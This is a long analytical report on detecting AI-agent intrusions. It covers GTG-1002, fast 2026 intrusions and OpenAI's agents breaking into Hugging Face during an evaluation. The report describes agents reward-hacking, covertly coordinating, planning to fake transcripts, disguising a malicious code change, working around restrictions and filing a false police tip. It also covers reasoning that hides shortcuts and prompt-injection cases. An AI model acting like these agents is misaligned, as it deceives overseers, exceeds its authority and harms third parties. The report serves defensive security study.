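False alarms would be a problem even without an attacker. As an invented example, suppose an organisation's agents carry out 10,000 tasks, one of which is part of an attack, and they object to half of harmful tasks and 1% of harmless ones. The security team would receive about 100 false objections and have a 50% chance of receiving an objection to the attack. The 100 alerts might be manageable if each came with a clear reason. But the organisation couldn't take a lack of objections as reassurance, because a successfully deceived agent sees no reason to object.

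### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's report drew immediate criticism. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools detect. An article from the news site BleepingComputer, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, quotes another researcher who called the report marketing. Anthropic had not answered the site's request for technical information.

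Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but shared some of the concerns. She wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress much the same, adding that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint, but the private sharing did not help organisations without such an agreement search their own logs, or help researchers check the account.

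Klein conceded that people had done the hardest part, which was building the framework. Klein estimated that without the AI, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. It still needed a human operator, which is why Anthropic hadn't called it fully automatic.

The 80 to 90% figure depends heavily on what you count. In the report's two timed examples, people account for between about 1% and 14% of the combined working time, while Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. Neither figure seems to include building the framework. A few minutes spent deciding whether to attack a government agency may also matter more than hours of scanning. The estimate plausibly describes who did the routine work, but it doesn't measure how much the campaign depended on the attackers.

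Later evidence supports Beaumont on the techniques. Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other accounts that Anthropic had banned, 832 in all, using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of actors whom Anthropic rated a medium risk, but it received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how GTG-1002 chained the techniques together. The catalogue has no entry for this kind of automated coordination. Anthropic designed the score and supplied the data, so the comparison helps explain Anthropic's judgement but does not independently confirm it.

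MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, now lists the campaign there as well. But the technique entry in *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* cites Anthropic's report as its source. MITRE is a little more cautious about who was responsible, describing the group as having a "likely China nexus".

The Mexican breach provides better outside evidence about how much of an attack a model can carry out. Gambit, the security company that investigated it, recovered logs of the attacker's prompts. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* gives Gambit's estimate that Claude handled about 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' systems. That estimate covers a different attacker and a narrower measure than Anthropic's figure for GTG-1002, so it can't confirm that figure, but it makes one of that size easier to believe.

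Anthropic has since become more open. In September 2026 it published indicators for several campaigns, in a report that found GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the report, although it gives no overall figures for how much misuse Anthropic detects. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so its indicators are little help to an organisation that wants to know whether GTG-1002 was in its network in September 2025.

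## Intrusions of 2026: how much time defenders have left

Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for years, which gave defenders plenty of time to hunt for it, but the criminals described in Anthropic's September 2026 report needed only hours.

Anthropic suspects that the attackers were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. In one case, they used a token stolen from a developer to get in without a password, and had full control of the victim's cloud environment about three hours later. In another, an affiliate broke into a company that provides online software and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied over 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

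Agents did nearly all the work in the 34-hour case. Anthropic doesn't claim this for the three-hour case. In its cases generally, people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit. The 34-hour case averaged about 50 minutes per organisation, but the tokens came from a store of login sessions, so the affiliate may have copied many of them at once.

Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they don't show how fast a typical intrusion is. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) repeats the timings without independent evidence. Others are also seeing intrusions by AI agents. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on attackers, counted 26 in 30 days. In December, CISA reported such intrusions across government and critical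 infrastructure (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

### How fast people already were

Incident responders mainly use two measures of time. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another, and dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices. For 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminals. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) puts the fastest data thefts at 72 minutes after entry. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), that figure is for the fastest quarter of cases and was 285 minutes a year earlier.

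Some of these intruders used AI, and Palo Alto Networks attributes part of the acceleration to it, but the figures mostly predate intrusions run by agents. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives a faster example from a group that gets in by telephoning employees. The closest comparison to Anthropic's three-hour case is in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), from the security company Sysdig, which describes an intruder who had help from AI. *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that this intruder also began with stolen credentials.

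| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One criminal group passes its access to another, median for 2025 | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| Fastest breakout of 2025 | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Takeover of an employee's account to theft of data, one case | Under 5 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Stolen credentials to control of a cloud environment, with AI help | 8 minutes | Brucato and Clark |
| Average criminal breakout, 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
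| Entry to theft of data, fastest quarter of cases | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
| Stolen token to control of a cloud environment, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | About 3 hours | Anthropic |
| Median dwell time, all cases in 2025 | 14 days | Mandiant |
| Median dwell time, espionage in 2025 | 122 days | Mandiant |

The short and long times can both describe the same intrusion. If a thief copies a database 72 minutes after getting in and the victim finds the intruder two weeks later, the dwell time is 14 days, but the victim had only 72 minutes to prevent the theft. The median dwell time rose from 11 days the year before, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers.

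A short handoff time doesn't always mean that the attackers worked quickly. In 2022, criminals typically took more than eight hours to pass access to a partner. That time fell to 22 seconds partly because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's tools during the initial infection.

### Acting fast and choosing fast

Three hours is slow by these figures. Programs have also attacked at machine speed for decades, since a worm copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. CrowdStrike reports that in May 2026 criminals used self-spreading malware to compromise more than 300 software packages in a single day, and that another campaign, which abused companies' access to AI models, sent nearly 200,000 requests in its first two minutes. Ordinary automation is enough to explain both speeds.

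Fast execution predates agents. A script can carry out its steps much faster than an agent, which has to wait for a model between them. But when a script meets something its author didn't expect, a person has to read the error, think of an alternative and type it. Agents can do this much more quickly, which is new.

The best public example is from Argentina. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an agent inside a healthcare organisation's network that changed tactics 29 seconds after running into a firewall or access control. Seventeen minutes after that, it had five hashed passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. The attacker compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations. A skilled person with a backup plan might also switch tactics in 29 seconds, but few people could keep up that pace across that many organisations.

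Meyers told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and agents about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. The command rate overstates how fast agents decide, because an agent can issue several commands after a single decision. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described a slower rate in July, when an agent completed an attack on one of the company's honeypots (decoy systems for studying intruders). The attack took 12 minutes and 42 seconds and produced 94 events, about one every eight seconds. The agent could respond to some output in under half a second, before a person could have read it.

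CrowdStrike could watch the agents in the Argentine case because the attacker had left the software that ran them exposed on the internet. Three other attackers in its October report had done the same, so its evidence comes from careless attackers. Better organised groups may work at a different speed.

Comparing whole intrusions, which require many decisions, is fairer than comparing a three-hour attack with a 27-second breakout. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, reports that agents helped an intruder do in under ten hours what would normally take weeks. Microsoft similarly found in its annual security report that AI had cut some of the work after entry from days to minutes, but had not produced new methods of attack (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

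### 360 calls in half an hour

In an invented example, an agent making 12 tool calls a minute sets off an alert, and an analyst takes 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is real. In that time the agent makes 360 more calls. A person typing 40 commands an hour would have typed only 20.

Many of those 360 calls may achieve nothing, so what matters is how many the intruder still needs. Suppose it takes 120 more calls to steal the data, including failures. The agent finishes in 10 minutes, 20 minutes before the analyst does. The person needs three hours, which leaves two and a half hours to lock the account. The defender is in time only if

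review time + containment time < calls still needed × time per call.

An agent may need more calls than a skilled person. But even if it needed three times as many, it would finish just as the analyst reached a decision, before anyone had locked anything.

In February 2026, a criminal group tricked an employee over the phone into giving up a login. CrowdStrike's threat hunters detected the intrusion after four minutes and told the customer after ten. The customer ended the intruder's sessions after 19 minutes, before any data left. That is a very good response, but by the same arithmetic, the agent in the example could have made 180 calls between the alert and the eviction, more than the 120 it needed.

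### When there is still time to hunt

The fifth of the six assumptions is that defenders have time to hunt for an intruder before it does harm. This fails if an agent can reach the data without waiting for anyone and the defenders need a person to review each alert. An analyst who searches the logs a week later can find out what the intruder took but can't prevent the theft.

CrowdStrike used to aim to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and deal with it in 60. A team that met this target would have stopped the three-hour intrusion with plenty of time to spare. Meyers told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead", and CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, said there was "no gap left to measure" between entry and spread, but that is too strong as a general claim.

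The assumption also holds when the attack has to wait for a person. Sometimes the attackers impose the wait themselves, as GTG-1002 did by requiring human approval for certain steps. The victim can also impose one. Suppose a new administrator account needs an employee's approval, and the employee takes two hours to respond. An agent can prepare the request in seconds, but the analyst in the example would finish 90 minutes before the employee responded. The delay helps defenders only if the attack needs that step and the employee checks the request properly.

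Spies are another exception, because they often want to stay. An agent may help them get in sooner, but they have to keep their access for as long as they want to read a ministry's mail, so hunting can still catch them. Mandiant found intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM who had gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. An organisation that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days may never learn how such intruders got in.

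Even a quick theft can lead to later activity that defenders have time to detect. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole a key to a victim's AI service and used it for about three weeks, mostly to attack other organisations. The victim could no longer prevent the original intrusion but had that time to notice the unexplained use and cancel the key.

### Cheaper tools and stolen models

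Intruders lived off the land partly to save money, since the victim's own tools were free. Custom malware takes skilled work to build, and much of that work is wasted once a security company learns to recognise the malware.

Agents weaken one reason for attackers to rely on a victim's own system tools, which is that custom malware takes work to replace once it is detected. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report, had agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden from attackers to defenders, who have to develop each new detection while the attacker replaces the malware with little effort. Microsoft also reports that attackers frequently use AI to make custom malware. A defender who took the living-off-the-land analogy literally would concentrate on misused system tools and might be unprepared for intruders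 who go back to using custom malware.

Anthropic's evidence for this is incomplete. It doesn't report how long each rebuild took or how often the new version escaped detection, and it says attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". Saving effort was also only part of the appeal of built-in tools. A newly built program lacks their trusted signatures, and allowlisting should block it however easy it was to build. CrowdStrike finds that what intruders do once inside has changed little, so defenders may recognise the behaviour of a program they have never seen. Lists of file hashes are affected most, since each rebuild produces a new hash.

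The ShinyHunters affiliates also did something much closer to living off the land, a comparison Anthropic itself makes. When they found keys to a victim's AI service, they used them to run their own attacks, so the victim paid for the computing and the activity appeared under the victim's name. The tools Volt Typhoon borrowed did only what a person typed, but the model these intruders borrowed could choose the next step, so the victim's account gave them an operator as well as tools.

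As attacks take less effort, Anthropic expects intruders to also target organisations that previously weren't worth attacking. Many of these won't have anyone watching for alerts at night.

### Whether defenders' AI closes the gap

Security companies have used automation for years to sort through more activity than people could read. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting service analyses 7 trillion events a day and reduces them to 14 million leads, which AI helps to rank. It sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year. The service couldn't work at that scale without automation, but CrowdStrike doesn't compare response times with and without AI, so the figures don't show how much time AI saves.

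AI also adds to defenders' work. In a summary of the same research, CrowdStrike (2026) reports that agents trigger 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity. Many of those agents belong to customers, and the company says attacks have become harder to distinguish from ordinary use of AI.

According to Mandiant, organisations discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, but the median dwell time got longer. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. In October 2026, Microsoft said that attackers were getting the benefits of AI first and that defenders should invest in it to catch up. Microsoft and CrowdStrike both sell AI defences, so they gain if customers believe there is a gap that products can close.

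Palo Alto Networks often found evidence of an attack in the victim's logs afterwards, but during the attack the security team had to piece it together from several unconnected systems. AI could plausibly shorten that review by joining the records quickly.

But review is sometimes a small part of the delay. In September 2026, intruders broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers, and agents then carried out the rest of the attack. The institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it, according to its own timings, which Columbus reports. Instant detection would have saved about 1% of that time. The volunteers had to gather in person, so a company with staff on duty should respond faster. But even in CrowdStrike's 19-minute success, nine minutes passed between the warning to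 the customer and the end of the intruder's sessions.

AI can't remove that kind of delay if it has to wait for someone with the authority to disconnect a system or lock an account. Eddy reports that CISA's December guidance urges organisations to authorise containment in advance.

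## Agents that broke rules with no attacker behind them

Every case so far has involved an attacker, even if the attacker was a researcher who only wrote an email or a help-desk ticket. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to, while trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents can attack software. In each task, the agent has to use a named flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR with Redwood Research, cites an estimate by the benchmark's authors that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the named flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging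 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 eventually joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

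About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Roughly 95% of the 700 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do.

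| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after agents cause an outage, and later rebuilds the affected service |
| 8 July | With evaluations running again, agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
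| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of agents was responsible for the breach. It could not tell which model powered the agents.

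### Why the agents did it

After working through about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, METR disagreed with the obvious explanation for the break-in, that the agents wanted the answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gave that explanation the week after OpenAI's announcement.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that gave them the correct flag for any task in the benchmark. But they had read about the benchmark and believed that its automated scorer would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show this. METR judges that learning about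 the scorer was a stronger motive than finding legitimate solutions, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had none.

OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check. The agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first night, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their score.

OpenAI instead emphasizes the search for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible if the agents began by looking for solutions and turned to the scorer later. OpenAI also writes that reasoning about the scorer kept many of them working on Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. Either way, this was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that elaborate cheating had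 become more common during the run and that training had reinforced it.

Some agents drifted away from their own tasks. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the others. By the end, some were working for a group that OpenAI had never set up, so it is only partly true that the agents were pursuing an assigned task by unauthorised means.

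METR writes that agents also realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they were generally inclined to help their peers and thought the research would be useful. Of 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. On the scale from unaware to reporting, these agents were clearly complicit, whereas the espionage campaign provided no clear case of complicity.

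One agent hesitated because its task did not cover harm to a real company, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to approve it, told it to. Others declined, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's account does not mention any agent that alerted a person.

### Claude on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

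In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model than those in the Hugging Face attack, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

That delay is more worrying than the tip. A tip website is meant to take messages from strangers, so an agent that fills in the form needs no stolen password and leaves no malware. The police could dismiss the message as worthless without learning that an AI model had written it. Anthropic was much better placed to find out because it held the transcript, but it still took two months.

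Anthropic had already reported some incidents that were easier to excuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cases in which models reached the open internet during evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. These models were misinformed about their situation, as Claude was in the espionage campaign, but this time by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports other configuration mistakes that the company's models had used, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems.

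An agent that works around a restriction is harder to excuse, because the restriction is evidence that somebody doesn't want the agent to go further. However, a misconfigured tool can look much the same as a deliberate limit.

### An intruder that barely hides

Living off the land implies an adversary who hides, as Volt Typhoon did for years. By contrast, OpenAI's agents caused an outage, and their messages were on a company system. One team had noticed similar activity in May.

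The agents did try to deceive, but their target was usually an automated scorer rather than a person. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and in the cases it saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the scorer. But at least one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocuous description, which would have misled any employee who read it.

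The signs here were plentiful but hard to connect. The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages seen in May were. A defender who expected stealth would have made the wrong search, looking for small anomalies in quiet accounts.

The operator also came from within the organisation. In the ServiceNow test, an investigator could trace the records back to the person who wrote the ticket. Here, the records would lead only to an OpenAI employee who started an evaluation. OpenAI chose the task, but the agents chose the target and the plan. The sixth assumption, that the tool takes no part in the decision, therefore fails more completely than it did in the Nx attack, where a model could accept or refuse a request that a person had written.

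The third assumption, that automated accounts behave regularly enough to baseline, is also doubtful. An agent whose job is to attack software produces alarming activity even on an ordinary day, and it may try something new whenever it gets stuck. But the assumption did not fail entirely, because the alert that exposed the agents was about unusual use of credentials, which the 2024 guidance tells defenders to watch for. That alert came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

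### Attack, insider or accident?

For Hugging Face, "attack" is the right word. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the break-in the "first autonomous agent cyber attack", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The company's staff had to remove an intruder from its systems, whatever the reason for the break-in. The word is less helpful afterwards. A victim of an attack normally wants to know who the attackers are, what they will target next and whether the police can stop them. Delangue instead made the kind of demands people make of a company that has caused damage, asking OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

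Thinking in terms of attack and defence led OpenAI to an incomplete fix. After the outage in early July, its security team closed the weakness it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. That would have been a sensible response to an outsider, who may give up or go elsewhere after losing a foothold. But OpenAI then resumed its evaluations, including the impossible tasks, and by 8 July the agents had a new way to exchange messages. The repair had removed an opportunity but not the agents' reason for using it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI concedes that it first understood even the Hugging Face break-in "primarily as a security issue". It now attributes the break-in to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer didn't want, when tasks were hard.

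Unlike "attack", the word "insider" conveys that the agents misused legitimate access to some of OpenAI's systems. They did so while recognising that they had gone beyond their task. Anthropic describes a related problem, agentic misalignment, in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The Hugging Face agents are a borderline case because their motivation, to get a passing score, came from the test that OpenAI gave them.

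An employer who discovers a dishonest employee takes away their access and looks for a motive, such as a grievance or a bribe. OpenAI took a step similar to removing access when it deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Removing a single agent would have achieved very little, because hundreds of others were running on the same model and most of them made the same choice. Precautions against insiders also tend to rely on honest colleagues. Requiring two people to approve a risky step works because two employees are unlikely to be corrupt in the same way at the same time, whereas two instances of one model may well be.

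OpenAI's position is closest to calling the break-in an accident. Its technical report describes the actions as "unintended" and a byproduct of attempting the evaluations. A defender who accepts this will ask which conditions made the break-in likely. The agents had impossible tasks and rarely gave up, and these evaluations ran without the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere. OpenAI has since begun to train its models to say when a task is broken, or to stop safely. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The result is encouraging but doesn't show which changes were responsible.

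This way of talking has drawn two conflicting complaints. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that people who play the episode down, for instance as a botched test environment, miss the point that a misaligned AI went rogue. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned". They argue that an investigation that focuses on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions risks making the company's defence for it. They were writing while a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were making inquiries.

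Both complaints can be right. After an airliner crash, investigators examine both the pilot's choices and the airline's training and schedules, and they don't treat either as an excuse for the other. In July 2026, agents did something they had described as unauthorised, and OpenAI had left them running without using monitoring it already had. "Accident" is the most useful of the three words for a developer, as long as it doesn't come to mean that nobody was responsible.

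The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR's own investigation was much narrower. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how effective the safeguards were. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that no redactions affected its conclusions except those it marks. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, would have.

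The choice of word is easier for the Philadelphia tip. No one has published a reason to think that Claude Haiku 4.5 was hostile to the police. An investigation of the police website would have found nothing to fix, so the remedy had to come from Anthropic.

### How far to trust written reasoning

METR's account of the motive depends heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked. If that writing is unreliable, the break-in might have had another purpose, and OpenAI might be fixing the wrong problem.

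Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the agents' written reasoning. They kept going after they had the correct flags, which would be odd if they only wanted answers, and their messages to each other were also about the scorer. In their reasoning, agents openly planned to fake evidence even though they expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts. METR isn't sure why they assumed the scorer would skip the reasoning. One possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, so the models had never had a reason to treat it as something a grader would see.

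Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

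The run was small and did not contribute to any product. In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused them to disappear in the small run.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 200 of 1,000 tasks and never mentions one that it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, 22 of the 822 transcripts without a mention come from tasks where it took a shortcut, or just under 3%. At 36.4%, the figure is 73 of 873, or just over 8%. An admission is good evidence at either rate, but the absence of one is about three times as likely to mislead an investigator at the higher rate.

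Models may also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. An investigator therefore can't assume that one model's transcripts reveal as much as another's, though a model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily use that ability to hide anything.

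A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals no motive. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, examined cases where a model misreported its own work. Often the reasoning contained no plan to deceive, only a remark that it was time to summarise what it had done. The study leaves open whether such a model means to deceive or is following a habit that happens to produce false reports. A court considering the same question about a careless employee could question the employee.

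About 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so those transcripts did not accurately record what happened. All the fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, though it acknowledges that better ones would have been harder to find. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These assistants tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one of them wrote up the malicious change with the innocuous description, it did not make clear that the act was deceptive. METR did not catch its assistants lying, but it isn't confident that it would have.

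An experiment would be better evidence of the agents' motive than more reading. If they broke in to learn how the scorer worked, then agents given the same tasks and a truthful description of the scorer should stop targeting Hugging Face. METR couldn't try this on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. In a related test after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model worked with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This shows that the setting can greatly affect behavior, but it doesn't establish why the agents broke in.

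These limits are serious, but the transcripts should be compared with the evidence investigators have about people. Nobody has a record of what Volt Typhoon's members were thinking as they typed. Hugging Face's 17,000 events were not enough to identify the model, let alone its aims. The transcripts showed what the agents expected the scorer to do, which agents had doubts and what they did about them. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, and few human intruders write down that much.

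OpenAI makes a stronger claim for reasoning as evidence, saying that if the monitoring it had in place by late August had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI is making the claim about its own system in hindsight, after studying the incident. The claim would also be weaker for a model whose training had taught it to leave things out of its reasoning, and customers usually have only the developer's word on whether that has happened.

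## Which methods of detection still work

The table compares the six cases on five points that matter to anyone trying to detect them.

| Case | Route of influence | Purpose served | Regularity of behaviour | Speed | What the agent knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot retrieved | The sender's | One ordinary-looking answer | A single answer, once the employee asked a related question | Nothing that showed the harm, as far as the published accounts go |
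| ServiceNow | Text in a help-desk ticket | The ticket author's | Routine reading and updating of tickets | Not reported | Unclear, since no transcript is public |
| Nx | Malware in a package that programmers installed | A thief's | Refusals, empty results or long lists of files | One search per machine, over a few hours | The request, in one version with a false reason |
| GTG-1002 | A false story told to an agent the attackers ran | Probably the Chinese state's | Standard techniques, with stops for human approval | Several requests a second at the peak | That the attack was an authorised test, which was untrue |
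| Intrusions of 2026 | Stolen tokens, in the ShinyHunters cases | Mostly criminals' | Familiar techniques, with quick changes when something blocked the agent | About three hours to control one cloud environment | Not published |
| Hugging Face | No attacker, only a test with impossible tasks | The agents' own aim of a passing score | Something new whenever they got stuck | Two days from the mass attack to eviction | That the attack was unethical and outside their task |

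A model chose at least some of the steps in all six cases, but the most important difference for detection is who ran the model. In EchoLeak, the ServiceNow test and the Nx attack, the victim's own assistant caused the harm, so the victim or its supplier could have recorded everything the assistant read and did. In GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers ran the agent and their victims saw only its effects, as they would with a human intruder. Hugging Face also saw only the effects, while OpenAI held the transcripts. The 2024 guidance works fairly well against an attacker's agent but much worse when the agent is the organisation's own.

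### Central, tamper-proof logs

CISA and its partners put logging first and recommend storing the logs where nobody can alter them. This works only if harmful events leave entries that the reader can interpret. In the ServiceNow test, a complete and unaltered log could still have recorded the actions under an innocent administrator's name.

Six of the ten agencies have since described the same problem in their advice on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses it to gain a purchasing agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent's identity is trusted, the audit logs look legitimate and the victim takes longer to notice the attack.

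Protecting logs from tampering matters at least as much as before. Many of the Hugging Face agents were interested in altering their own transcripts, and an agent can destroy evidence without having a motive. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

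Logs also need to record arguments, the details a model fills in when it calls a tool. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five DeepSeek and Claude set-ups invented customer profiles, along with misleading text that asked for more data than the task allowed. In 40 of the 90 sessions with an explicit privacy rule, the model still put protected details into its tool call. The calls were otherwise valid, so the leak would have been visible in a log of the arguments but not in a log of only tool names and times.

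Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions to measure how much reading the contents of tool calls improves detection. The study scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors that saw only tool names, response lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments scored about 0.64. The best detector that read the arguments and responses scored 0.975.

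One drawback of logging contents is that the log then holds copies of whatever sensitive material the agent handled. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that long reasoning and large amounts of context produce huge, repetitive records. Finding the source of an attack in them is itself a research problem. *AgentTracer* (2026) tests software that tries to identify the exact log line where planted text reached the agent, in a log with about 3,000 ordinary tool calls for each attack call.

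### Behavioural baselines

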